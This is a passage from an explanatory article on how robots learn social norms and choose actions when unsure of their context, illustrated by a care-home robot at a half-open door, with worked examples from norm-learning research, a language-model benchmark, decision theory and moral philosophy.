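| Reading, library | 1.0 | [0.63, 1.0] | [0.75, 0.97] |
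| Reading, boardroom | 0.93 | [0.59, 0.95] | [0.73, 0.95] |
| Listening, library | 0.96 | [0.61, 0.98] | [0.77, 0.99] |
| Listening, boardroom | 1.0 | [0.63, 1.0] | [0.76, 0.99] |
| Talking, library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking, boardroom | 1.0 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking, library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking, boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
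| Using computers, library | 0.95 | [0.60, 0.96] | [0.36, 0.98] |
| Using computers, boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |
| Drinking, library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |
| Drinking, boardroom | 0.72 | [0.44, 0.81] | [0.44, 0.81] |

The sure agent's interval contains the human figure in all ten cases that have one, while the unsure agent's interval misses it in six. Three of these misses are 0.03 or less. The large ones concern talking in both places and walking in the library, actions that people judged very differently in the two contexts. Reading and listening were acceptable almost everywhere, so mixing up the contexts did little harm for those actions.

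For talking in the library, the unsure agent is further from the truth than the sure agent, but its interval is narrower (0.21 wide, compared with 0.37). Anyone comparing the two intervals without the human figure would trust the less accurate agent.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. If each observation has a weight of 1/30 and the sure agent makes 30 observations in each place, its intervals will be (29/30)³⁰ ≈ 0.36 wide, close to the published widths. Adding 15 observations of permitted talking from the boardroom to its final interval for talking in the library, [0.27, 0.64], gives [0.56, 0.78], almost exactly what the unsure agent learned. The boardroom evidence raises the estimate, and the extra observations narrow the interval.

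Sarathy and colleagues expected an agent that was unsure of its context to be less certain of its norms, but they also expected the additional data to narrow its intervals. For all four actions with data from both places, the additional data had the larger effect, and the intervals narrowed.

The unsure agent also formed beliefs about actions for which it had no data in the relevant context. The sure agent's interval for drinking in the library remained at [0, 1], while the unsure agent used boardroom observations to reach [0.29, 0.89]. The boardroom observations contained nothing about computers, however, so they widened its well-supported interval for using computers in the library from [0.60, 0.96] to [0.36, 0.98].

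Treating the doubtful observations differently would avoid the false precision. An observation with only a 50% chance of coming from the library is like a statement from a witness who is 50% reliable. Someone talking would then count as [0.5, 1] support for the library norm, not [1, 1]. The same 15 observations would give [0.36, 0.78], which contains the human figure of 0.42 and is wider than the sure agent's interval. Simply reducing the weight p₂ would make the error smaller but still narrow the interval.

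The simulation shows what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. It has two contexts and one route between them, and the researchers decided in advance where the second agent would be unsure. The learner also received people's judgments directly, whereas a robot watching someone talk in a library would have to work out whether talking is permitted or the person is breaking a rule.

### What Pepper learned by asking

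Asking avoids that last problem. On the campus tour described earlier, the experimenter first confirmed or corrected the type of place at each of the ten locations, so Pepper never had to learn a norm while in doubt about its context. Pepper then asked the experimenter whether particular actions were permitted there, picking them at random from a set of six that included talking loudly, walking, and watching through its camera. Ayub and Wagner limited it to three yes-or-no questions per location, which took about ten seconds, to avoid annoying people.

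Pepper learned 24 norms across five types of place, including a ban on using its camera in a bathroom. It held 18 of them with complete certainty, because a single answer set the interval to [1, 1] for yes or [0, 0] for no. The other six had intervals of [0, 0.5] or [0.5, 1] because Pepper received conflicting answers at two places of the same type.

The certainty means little, because Pepper had asked about each "certain" norm only once. It could ask at most 30 questions, and one answer for each of the 18 certain norms plus two for each of the six with conflicting answers already makes 30. Every norm that Pepper asked about twice therefore received conflicting answers. Under the update rule above, one answer would have left most of the interval open.

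The intervals for the conflicting answers are also hard to interpret. Pepper heard that it could not talk quietly in the first library and that it could in the second, and ended with [0, 0.5]. Read literally, this interval means that no evidence supports talking quietly, although one of the two answers did. With equal weights, Sarathy and colleagues' rule would give [0.5, 0.5].

The two libraries may really have had different norms, in which case "library" was too broad a context. But dividing contexts more finely leaves less evidence for each. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, used the same learning algorithm for polite requests, such as a customer saying "I could use some noodles" to a waiter. They collected 74 sets of judgments from 37 people. They could use all 74 to learn a norm that ignored the context,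 but only 17 to 20 to learn one that depended on both the place and the listener's role.

Ayub and Wagner's experiment shows that a robot can collect norms by asking. They left having the robot act on those norms to later work, so the experiment doesn't show that asking would improve its behavior.

### Inferring norms with Bayes' rule

Other researchers give each possible norm a single probability or odds. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, compare each candidate norm H with the hypothesis H₀ that there are no norms. After an observation D,

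new odds = old odds × P(D | H) / P(D | H₀)

The simulated agents travel between the points of a network, and a typical norm forbids passing through a certain point. An observer sees the routes and any signs of disapproval. In the experiments, there is a 99% chance that somebody notices a violation, a 99% chance that they then object, and a 1% chance that somebody objects for an unrelated reason.

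With these settings, one rebuke is strong evidence for a norm. Suppose the odds that visitors must knock are 1 to 2. If someone walks in without knocking and gets a rebuke, the odds rise 98-fold, to 49 to 1. If nobody objects, they fall to about 1 to 100. Compliance is weaker evidence. When someone has two equally good routes and takes the one the norm allows, the odds only double, so about seven such choices equal one rebuke.

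Using both kinds of evidence made the method robust to rule-breaking. When agents ignored the norms 30% of the time, 67% of the learner's plans after 20 observations complied with the true norms, compared with 5% and 0% for two earlier methods. But 67% is still low, even though the learner followed, as a precaution, the 18 most likely norms in a scenario that had only seven.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) tests a similar idea in a simulated world where agents gather apples and keep a river clean. A newcomer considered 68 possible norms while watching three experienced agents follow five of them. It assumed that everyone knew and mostly obeyed the same norms, and it accepted a norm when it judged the norm's probability to be at least 95%. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the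 norms it accepted were real.

Some of the false norms arose by accident from the environment. The experienced agents cleaned the river regularly, so nobody moved about while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. It also tended to miss a real duty for farmers to pay cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. A care-home robot could similarly infer a ban on entering an empty room that nobody has a reason to enter, or fail to learn a duty that busy staff often neglect.

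Later work reduced the need to list every candidate norm in advance. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, generate candidates from a grammar and search among them. They tried this method on a simulated robot arm. Uncertainty about the context has received less attention. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) leaves norms with rich context conditions to future work, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan let their learner observe everything.

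Bayes' rule can still handle uncertainty about the context and the norm together. Suppose the robot assigns probabilities of 55% to a common room, 40% to a bedroom and 5% to an emergency when a nurse walks through the half-open door without knocking. The robot is 80% confident that nurses must knock at bedrooms. It expects a nurse to enter without knocking 90% of the time in a common room and always in an emergency. In a bedroom, it expects this 10% of the time if the norm exists and 90% of the time if it doesn't.

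If the robot were certain that the room was a bedroom, its confidence in the norm would fall from 80% to 31%. Because it is unsure, its confidence falls only to 72%. The probability of a bedroom also drops from 40% to 16%, and that of an emergency rises from 5% to almost 8%. The calculation attributes the surprise partly to the norm being weaker than the robot thought and partly to the room not being a bedroom.

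### Intervals or single probabilities

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, argue for intervals partly because they require no prior probabilities, which are hard to justify for the norms of an unfamiliar community. Intervals also distinguish ignorance from conflict. A single probability of 0.5 could mean that the robot knows nothing about a norm or that a hundred people are evenly divided over it. With intervals, the first case would be [0, 1] and the second close to [0.5, 0.5].

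The third reason is that evidence can be ambiguous. Olson and Forbus imagine a child at a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor without anyone objecting. This suggests that throwing shells is either obligatory or optional, but doesn't show which. Dempster-Shafer theory can assign mass to the pair of possibilities without dividing it between them.

The first advantage is smaller than it seems, because the designer still has to choose the weights. With a weight of 1/30 on each new observation, 30 clear answers leave an interval 0.36 wide, but with a weight of 1/10 they leave one only 0.04 wide. A prior is at least an explicit assumption about the world.

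The second advantage doesn't require intervals either, because a Bayesian learner can store a probability for every possible level of agreement in the community, from 0% to 100%. This distribution is broad after two conflicting answers and narrow after a hundred evenly split ones, even though its average is 0.5 both times. A learner that keeps only the average loses this information.

The meaning of the bounds is also not fully settled. Smets (2000) lists several distinct models called Dempster-Shafer theory and blames the shared name for most of the confusion and errors in the literature. A robot may also have to reduce the interval to one number to act. *Towards a computational model of social norms* (2018) uses the lower bound. In its example, the masses are 0.4 for yes, 0.1 for no and 0.5 for undecided, so the belief is 0.4. The midpoint of the interval would be 0.65, which could lead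 to the opposite decision.

The case for single probabilities is stronger than the case for intervals when a robot is uncertain about its context, because the robot can use ordinary multiplication to factor that uncertainty into what it learns about a norm. However, someone has to estimate how often people break each norm. Intervals are still useful for showing that the robot has hardly any evidence about a norm, provided that doubtful observations don't narrow them.

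### How well current models infer a group's norms

Language models can guess the norm from what they see, without this machinery. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do so. Its motivating example is a new employee at a care home, who has to pick up unwritten customs such as when to change the television channel. In the benchmark, a model controls a newcomer in a simulated community of six to ten agents, such as the customers of a café. The community enforces a hidden norm, and a red X marks anyone who breaks it. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as a rule about which door to leave by, so that models cannot rely on customs learned in training.

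After 200 steps, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and must complete new errands without breaking the actual norm. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that models follow written house rules, even reversed ones. Human participants reached 88%, but this figure uses the best result for each norm, so it overstates how well a typical person would do.

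The models learned mainly from their own penalties. Their guesses about the norm improved less after another agent received a penalty, and hardly at all after they saw acceptable behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep a minimum distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but revised this belief only after receiving a penalty itself. Under Cranefield and colleagues' settings, a single unpunished violation would have cut the odds that the rule existed about fiftyfold.

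Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' actions. This raised its success on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still barely revised its ideas after watching other agents.

Learning this way would be a serious problem in a care home, where a robot should not have to enter a resident's room without knocking to learn that it must knock. Real feedback is also harder to use than feedback in NormGym, where penalties are public and immediate, the norm never changes, and the model receives a full description of its surroundings. A resident may say nothing at the time and complain to a nurse the next day, after the robot has visited many rooms.

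### Keeping the two doubts apart

Suppose a robot stores a single number for each door, the probability that it has to knock, and that the number for one door is 0.4. The robot might be certain that the room is a bedroom but only 40% confident that this home requires knocking on bedroom doors, or it might be certain of the norm but only 40% confident that the room is a bedroom. The stored number is the same in both cases, but to resolve its uncertainty the robot would have to learn more about the home's norms in the first case and about the room in the second.

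In the first case, the robot should ask or watch the staff, and in the second it should look again. It can apply what it learns about the custom to every bedroom in the home, while what it learns about the room will help only at that door.

A robot's wrong belief about its context may last only as long as the visit, but if the robot learns a norm from that belief, it will carry the mistake into every similar room. To limit this, the robot can save each observation with its belief about the context at the time, and recalculate the norms when it finds out where it was. The unsure agent in the simulation became certain of its location again once it was inside the boardroom. If it had kept its observations from the threshold separate, it could then have stopped counting the boardroom's talking as evidence about the library's norms.

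## Weighting each context's norms by its probability

The robot at the half-open door has a belief over three contexts and knows the norms of each, but it still has to settle on one action. The most-probable-context rule, described earlier, uses only the likeliest context. Under the belief-weighted rule, the robot takes every context into account and chooses the action a that minimizes

Σ b(c) · loss(a, c)

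Here b(c) is the probability of context c, and loss(a, c) measures how bad action a is in that context, with zero for the best action available. The sum is the action's expected loss, which is the average loss over many doors where the robot has the same well-calibrated belief and takes the same action.

### Entering, knocking and calling out compared

Norms that make an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted don't come with such numbers, so somebody has to supply them, which is a problem in its own right. The care-home example uses these:

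| Action | Common room (0.55) | Private bedroom (0.40) | Emergency (0.05) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Knock and wait | 2 | 0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Call out from the doorway | 3 | 5 | 10 | 4.15 |

In a common room, knocking and waiting wastes a little time, and calling out may also wake somebody. In a bedroom, a voice from the doorway intrudes much less than a robot beside the bed. In an emergency, calling out delays help briefly, but a robot that knocks could wait a long time for an unconscious person to answer. The expected loss of knocking and waiting is therefore 0.55 × 2 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.1.

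A robot using the most-probable-context rule would enter, which has the highest expected loss of the three choices, almost twice that of calling out. A robot using the belief-weighted rule would call out, even though calling out is not the best action in any of the three contexts. Entering is a serious mistake in a bedroom and knocking is a serious mistake in an emergency, but calling out is at worst a moderate mistake.

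The two rules agree when the robot is sure enough of its context. If it assigned a 99% probability to a common room and 1% to a bedroom, entering would have an expected loss of 0.2, the lowest of the three.

Errors in the small probabilities can make a robot that uses the belief-weighted rule choose the wrong action. With the overconfident classifier's figures from earlier (0.65, 0.34 and 0.005), knocking and waiting appears to have an expected loss of 1.8, against 3.7 for calling out, so the robot would knock and incur the true expected loss of 6.1. An error in the prior can also change which action is best. Calling out would still be best if 2% of doors led to emergencies instead of 1%, but at 0.5% knocking would be slightly better (3.7 against 4.0). Under the most-probable-context rule, the robot would enter in all of these cases.

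### A doctor, ten miners and an action that is never best

Philosophers found the same pattern while debating what people ought to do when they lack information. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes an example that Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill has no way to tell which. Jackson concludes that she should prescribe drug A, although she knows one of the other drugs would be better.

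Derek Parfit took a second case from a 1980 book by Donald Regan, and *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) made it widely known. Ten miners are trapped, either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft.

| Action | Deaths if the miners are in A | Deaths if the miners are in B |
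|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 0 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 10 | 0 |
| Block neither shaft | 1 | 1 |

If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking either one leads to five expected deaths and blocking neither leads to one. A slight clue in favour of shaft A shouldn't change the decision, because blocking A leads to fewer expected deaths only if the probability that the miners are there is above 90%. Rescuers who always blocked the likelier shaft would block A even at 51%.

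Kolodny and MacFarlane think it obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, and they expect most moral theories to agree, not only those that add up consequences. Their interest is in an argument that seems to prove otherwise:

1. If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.
2. If the miners are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B.
3. The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.
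4. So either we ought to block shaft A or we ought to block shaft B.

Each premise sounds right, but the conclusion is wrong. Kolodny and MacFarlane blame modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from "if P, then Q" and P. On their account, "if the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A" describes what the rescuers ought to do once their information includes the fact that the miners are in shaft A. If the miners are there but the rescuers don't know it, it doesn't follow that the rescuers ought to block that shaft.

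Giving up modus ponens is controversial, and some philosophers explain the puzzle without doing so. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2026) proposes an alternative account of "ought" for such cases. The robot's designer doesn't have to settle this debate, because it is about why the argument fails, not whether to leave both shafts open.

### Robots that pick a context and then obey it

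A norm of the form C ⇒ D(A) raises the same problem as the conditionals in the miners case. "In a bedroom, knocking is obligatory" is true, but a robot must know that it is outside a bedroom before it can safely infer a duty to knock. If it picks the most likely context and then follows that context's norms, it acts as if it knew the context when it has only guessed.

In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) formalize the context-first design. They group norms with roles, actions and objects into an "institution", which represents the robot's current social context. In their running example, football, children in a meadow can set up the institution by treating two trees as goalposts and making one child the goalkeeper, and robots at a tournament can use the same norms with real goals. An agent joins or leaves the institution when its role changes. The links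 between the institution and the physical world are binary rather than probabilistic.

This works well for football, because the players agree that a game has started. Separating the norms from the setting also lets designers reuse them and check a robot's plan against them. But nobody tells a robot in the corridor that an emergency has started, so the design needs a further step to handle uncertainty about which institution is in force.

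Reasoning case by case is safe for plain facts. Suppose every bedroom in the home has an alarm cord and every common room has an alarm button. A robot that doesn't know which room it is looking into can still conclude that the room has an alarm. Kolodny and MacFarlane explain that such conclusions hold because, unlike claims about what someone ought to do, they are true or false regardless of what anyone knows.

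A conclusion that holds in every context can fail when the robot doesn't know which context it is in. Whichever shaft holds the miners, the best action is to block that shaft, but rescuers who don't know where the miners are ought to block neither. At the half-open door, calling out is the right choice for a robot that is uncertain of its context, even though it would be wrong in every context if the robot knew which one it was in. If one particular action is best in every context, the robot can safely choose it, because its expected loss is zero.

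Requiring a high probability doesn't fix the context-first design either. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a driver at a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, but the driver still ought not to speed through. If the only danger were a mud puddle, speeding might be fine at the same probability. They quote Allan Gibbard's explanation that facts about what would be best in each case only rank the options, while deciding under uncertainty also requires knowing how much better or worse they are. The three deontic operators have the same limitation, so the belief-weighted rule needs losses.

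### Whether "ought" depends on the facts or the evidence

Objectivists reject the verdict that Jill should prescribe drug A. They hold that the right action is the one that would actually be best, whatever the agent knows. Mason cites Fred Feldman, who discusses a case like Jackson's and insists that the doctor ought to prescribe the drug that would in fact cure the patient. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham (2021) tentatively defends objectivism about which actions are morally wrong. If objectivists are right and the person behind the door has collapsed, the robot ought to enter, even if its evidence suggests that the person is napping.

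Ordinary advice gives this view some support. If someone who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A," the adviser seems to be correcting them. A nurse who knew that the resident had collapsed could correct the robot in the same way.

The robot can't follow the instruction to do whatever the facts require, because it doesn't know all of them. G. E. Moore replied that people may be justified in saying they ought to do something if it is probably best in light of all the facts. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this doesn't help the rescuers, who are certain that leaving both shafts open is not the best choice in light of all the facts. Likewise, the robot is certain that calling out is not the best choice in that sense. Other objectivists separate what a person ought to do from what it would be unreasonable or blameworthy to do. They can say that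 entering was right but that a robot without the facts would have been reckless to enter. A designer who accepts this still has to build the robot to avoid recklessness, so the choice of decision rule hardly depends on whether objectivism is right.

The argument does matter for testing and for reviews after an incident. Suppose a benchmark gives a point only for the best action in the true context. At doors like this one, a robot that always entered would score 60%, one that always knocked 40%, and one that always called out zero. Mason, who defends the evidence-based view, accepts that people use "right" in several ways. Jill might say afterwards that drug B would have been right, meaning that she has learned something for next time. Care-home staff could conclude that the robot should be quicker to suspect a collapse when a lamp is on the floor, without saying that it chose badly given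 what it knew.

The evidence-based view has its own version of Jackson's problem. Mason describes a case from Holly Smith in which a doctor, Harry, has three treatments that could each cure his patient. He doesn't know the probabilities, only that the worst outcomes are, in increasing order of severity, loss of the use of a foot, of the left hand, and of the right hand. A colleague who knows the probabilities tells him that the treatment threatening the foot isn't the best choice given those probabilities, but doesn't say which is. Harry may still sensibly choose it, because he can't work out which alternative is better and either might leave his patient without the use of a hand. The belief-weighted rule wouldn't help a robot in his position, which would need something like a worst-case rule.

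### Norms that resist averaging

Multiplying losses by probabilities allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any norm. Some people think that certain norms, such as a ban on entering an occupied bedroom uninvited, should not be open to this kind of trade. A designer could instead limit the probability of violating them:

P(action a breaks norm n) ≤ δ

The designer chooses the limit δ for each norm. A limit of zero would forbid almost everything, since a robot can rarely be certain that it won't break a norm, while a very high limit would hardly constrain the robot at all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, therefore includes both unacceptable and acceptable risk among the things a theory of absolute prohibitions has to handle.

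At the half-open door, entering has a 40% chance of breaking a norm, knocking and waiting has a 5% chance, and calling out has a 45% chance. A single 5% limit on the chance of any violation would therefore allow only knocking and waiting. Under that limit, calling out from a bedroom doorway, standing beside the bed, and leaving a collapsed person on the floor would all count as equally serious.

Separate limits can reflect those differences but may leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose the limits are a 10% chance of entering a bedroom uninvited and a 1% chance of delaying help in an emergency. Entering exceeds the first limit, and both knocking and calling out exceed the second. The designer must choose which limit to relax, which requires the comparison between norms that the limits were meant to avoid.

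A compromise is to discard the actions that exceed a limit and choose the remaining action with the lowest expected loss. With only the 10% limit on uninvited entry, the robot at the half-open door would still call out. If its belief were instead 30% common room, 20% bedroom and 50% emergency, entering would have an expected loss of 4 and calling out 6.9, but the robot could not enter because the 20% chance of a bedroom exceeds the limit. The home would protect privacy more strictly, but people who have collapsed would get help more slowly.

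Each limit also needs a defined time period. In the invented home, a robot that passes 100 half-open doors a day sees someone lying down behind about 15 of them. If it knocks and waits each time, its risk of delaying help in an emergency stays within a 5% limit at every door. Over the day, however, it has a 54% chance of delaying help in at least one emergency, assuming that the doors are independent. A daily limit of 5% would be far stricter, and what the robot may do at one door would depend on the risks it had already taken at others.

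Another alternative to averaging is to rank the norms, so that a lower norm matters only when the higher ones don't decide the question. This works when the robot knows which norms apply. When it is uncertain, a strict ranking lets the top norm decide even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that it applies. A robot that ranked rescue above privacy would therefore enter the room of every napping resident. Ignoring the top norm below some small probability would prevent this, but the ranking would then need its own cutoff.

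In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) describe a mixture of the two approaches, in which a robot ranks its norms and uses numerical weights only among norms of equal rank. The system they built uses weights alone. Its robot vacuum cleaner gives a weight of 40,000 to preventing injury to people, 200 to avoiding damage to itself, 5 to not interrupting someone who is talking, and 1 to keeping the rooms clean. With gaps this large, the weights act almost like a ranking, but a lighter norm can still outweigh a small risk of violating a heavier one. For example, a 1 in 8,000 chance of an injury counts as much as one certain interruption.

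### Averaging losses and averaging actions

A robot that moves continuously might seem to have a simpler option, which is to work out the best movement for each context and take the weighted average. Suppose the best action in the common room is to stop two metres inside the door, in a bedroom to stay at the threshold, and in an emergency to go three metres in, to the person's side. The average is

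0.55 × 2 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.25 metres

A robot standing 1.25 metres inside the room has intruded if the room is a bedroom, and is still too far away to reach the person if they have collapsed. This behaviour is not correct under any of the norm sets. Similarly, a robot that averaged "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" would drive straight into the person in its path.

The belief-weighted rule averages losses instead. The robot scores each available action in every context, weights each score by the context's probability, and carries out the action with the lowest total, without blending it with any other. It chooses to call out because that action has the lowest weighted loss, though calling out may look like a compromise between entering and staying outside. A robot that could only enter or knock would never arrive at calling out by averaging. In navigation, Banisetty and Feil-Seifer's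 proposal to weight a planner's objectives by the context probabilities can work the same way if the planner applies the weights to the scores of each possible path and the scores share a common scale.

Choosing a context at random in proportion to its probability doesn't help either. The robot would enter 60% of the time, which is the combined probability of the common room and the emergency, and knock 40% of the time. Its expected loss would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6.1 = 7.24, compared with 6.1 if it always knocked. A random mixture of actions can't have a lower expected loss than the best single action in it.

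### Decisions over time when the context stays hidden

The loss table treats each action as final. A real robot can call out, listen, and then enter or leave, and its later choices can use what it has learned in the meantime. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In this model, a hidden state changes over time, the robot receives observations that depend on it, and each action has a loss and may change the state. Here the context is the hidden state. The best plan satisfies

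V(b) = min over a of [ Σ b(c) · loss(a, c) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

V(b) is the lowest total expected loss the robot can achieve starting from belief b. The first term in the brackets is the expected loss of the belief-weighted rule. The second term adds the expected loss from then on. For each observation o that might follow action a, the robot revises its belief to b′ and continues with the best plan from there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later losses.

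The belief-weighted rule is the special case in which the robot makes only one decision. Including later decisions can change how the actions at the door compare. A loss of 100 for knocking and waiting in an emergency makes sense if the robot keeps waiting. A robot that planned to knock, wait ten seconds and go in if nobody answered would do much less harm, so part of the advantage of calling out comes from assuming that the robot sticks with its first action.

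A common shortcut called QMDP assumes that the hidden state will become known after the next action. This makes planning much easier, but it gives the robot no reason to act just to gain information, because the method assumes the information will arrive anyway. The robot would call out only if doing so were worthwhile apart from what it might learn.

The choice of rule also affects how the robot behaves as its belief changes. Suppose the probability of an emergency stays at 5% while the camera readings alternately favor a common room and a bedroom. Near the point where the two are equally likely, a robot using the most-probable-context rule switches between entering, with an expected loss of 9.5, and knocking, with an expected loss of 5.95, so a tiny change in belief has a large effect on the expected loss. Under the belief-weighted rule, the robot switches only where two actions have equal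 expected losses, so a small error that changes its action there has little effect on the expected loss.

Planning with a hidden state takes a lot of computation. If there are only three contexts, two probabilities describe the robot's belief, since the third follows from them, and a computer can work out a plan in advance. The belief would need 149 probabilities to cover the 150 combinations of place, activity and people mentioned earlier, and designers would have to settle for approximations.

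Kasenberg and Scheutz deal with a related problem, in which the robot knows the present situation but not what will happen next. They write norms in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "until" and so can express norms such as "do not talk to a person until they have finished speaking". At each time step the robot may suspend a norm, for a penalty equal to the norm's weight. It looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty, discounting each later step by 1%.

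In one simulation, the vacuum cleaner finds a puddle that could damage it. Waiting three steps for the puddle to evaporate leaves the room dirty, for a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 ≈ 2.97. Vacuuming it up has a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. In another simulation, broken glass lies on the floor, and there is a 12.5% chance at each step that a person will walk in and be hurt. Leaving the glass for even one step has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up even though the glass will damage it. If the robot can warn the person, it does that instead, even though it will probably interrupt a phone call. The warning has an expected penalty of about 4 and leaving the glass there for good adds 100, for a total of about 104, compared with 200 for vacuuming it up.

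The belief-weighted rule has the same form if the loss of an action in a context is the sum of the weights of the norms it breaks there. For a single decision,

expected loss = Σ w(n) · P(a breaks n)

where w(n) is the weight of norm n. In the vacuum-cleaner simulations, the probability comes from not knowing what the person will do next. At the half-open door, it comes from not knowing which norms apply. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot always knows where the glass is and whether the person is on the phone, and they left hidden states to future work.

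The evidence that the method chooses well is also limited. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, reports that the results matched the researchers' intuitions in every simulation, but each simulation had only a few norms. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. With ten norms, the planner has to evaluate 1,024 combinations of keeping and suspending them for each ordinary action, even without a hidden context.

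### The parallel with moral uncertainty

The choice between the two rules has a close counterpart in ethics. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord ask how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is true. One answer, "my favourite theory", is to follow the theory that seems most likely and ignore the rest, as the most-probable-context rule does with contexts. Where theories can be compared, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. This is how good or bad the option is according to each theory, averaged across theories and weighted by their probabilities. The belief-weighted rule averages in the same way, with contexts in place of theories and losses in place of choiceworthiness.

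A standard objection to "my favourite theory" is that its result depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities, and this applies to contexts too. Suppose a designer replaces "common room" with "lounge" and "reading room", each with the common room's norms and a probability of 27.5%. The bedroom, at 40%, becomes the most probable context, so a robot using the most-probable-context rule now knocks instead of entering, although nothing about the door has changed. Under the belief-weighted rule, the two new contexts together contribute exactly what the old one did, so the robot still calls out.

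A well-known difficulty with averaging is that moral theories may not share a unit. If one theory counts suffering and another counts broken promises, it is hard to say how much suffering is as bad as one broken promise. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose a voting method. It scores each option under each theory by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, then adds these scores, weighted by each theory's probability. In the door example, knocking scores 0.7, entering 0.4 and calling out −1.1. Calling out comes last despite having the lowest expected loss, because the rankings don't show that it is never much worse than the best action.

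Losses are easier to compare across contexts than across moral theories because the contexts differ in their facts, and the same people can judge all of them by the same values. A nurse may find it hard to quantify the harm of walking in on a resident who is dressing, but can confidently say that leaving someone on the floor is worse. The robot can also find out which context it was in by going through the door, whereas no observation would tell a person which moral theory is true.

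Comparing losses across contexts still takes work, and the robot's decision depends on it. If the home doubled all the losses in the bedroom column, the ranking of actions within each context would stay the same, with entering still worst in the bedroom and knocking still best. But the expected loss of calling out would rise to 6.15, just above the 6.1 for knocking and waiting, so the robot would knock. Adding the same amount to every loss in a column would never change the decision, so the home can safely set the loss of the best action in each context to zero. The home does have to get right how large the differences between losses are in one context relative to another. Residents who value their privacy and relatives who worry about falls may disagree about those relative sizes.

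## When one mistake costs more than another

Suppose for a moment that nobody has collapsed, so the half-open door leads either to a common room or to a private bedroom. The robot can follow the strict norms of the bedroom and knock, or the lax norms of the common room and enter. Let p be the probability of a bedroom. Wrongly following the strict norms costs s, and wrongly following the lax norms costs l. Knocking then has an expected loss of (1 − p) · s, and entering has an expected loss of p · l. Knocking is better when (1 − p) · s < p · l, which rearranges to

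p > s / (s + l)

In the care-home example, needlessly knocking at a common room has a loss of 2 and walking into a bedroom without knocking has a loss of 20. The robot should knock when the probability that the room is a bedroom exceeds 2/22, or 9.1%, so it should knock even if it is 90% sure that the room is a common room. Right at the threshold, 10 of every 11 knocks are unnecessary. Staff who watched the robot might conclude that it recognizes rooms poorly, even though it is acting on the losses they gave it.

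The threshold depends only on the ratio of l to s. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the robot in effect follows the most-probable-context rule. Using that rule with two contexts therefore amounts to assuming that both mistakes are equally bad.

### Cost-sensitive classification and the option to abstain

The same formula is central to cost-sensitive classification, the part of machine learning that deals with errors of unequal cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment although the payment is probably legitimate. Elkan's version allows correct decisions to have costs as well:

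p* = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁)

Here cᵢⱼ is the cost of acting as if class i is true when class j is true. If class 1 is the bedroom, class 0 is the common room, and correct actions have zero cost, the expression becomes s / (s + l).

Many classifiers report whichever class has a probability above 50%. A designer can move that cut-off by changing the mix of training examples. For example, keeping only one common-room picture in ten would make the classifier's 50% correspond to a true probability of 9.1%. Elkan recommends leaving the training set alone and applying the threshold to the classifier's probabilities, which also lets a home revise its losses without retraining the classifier.

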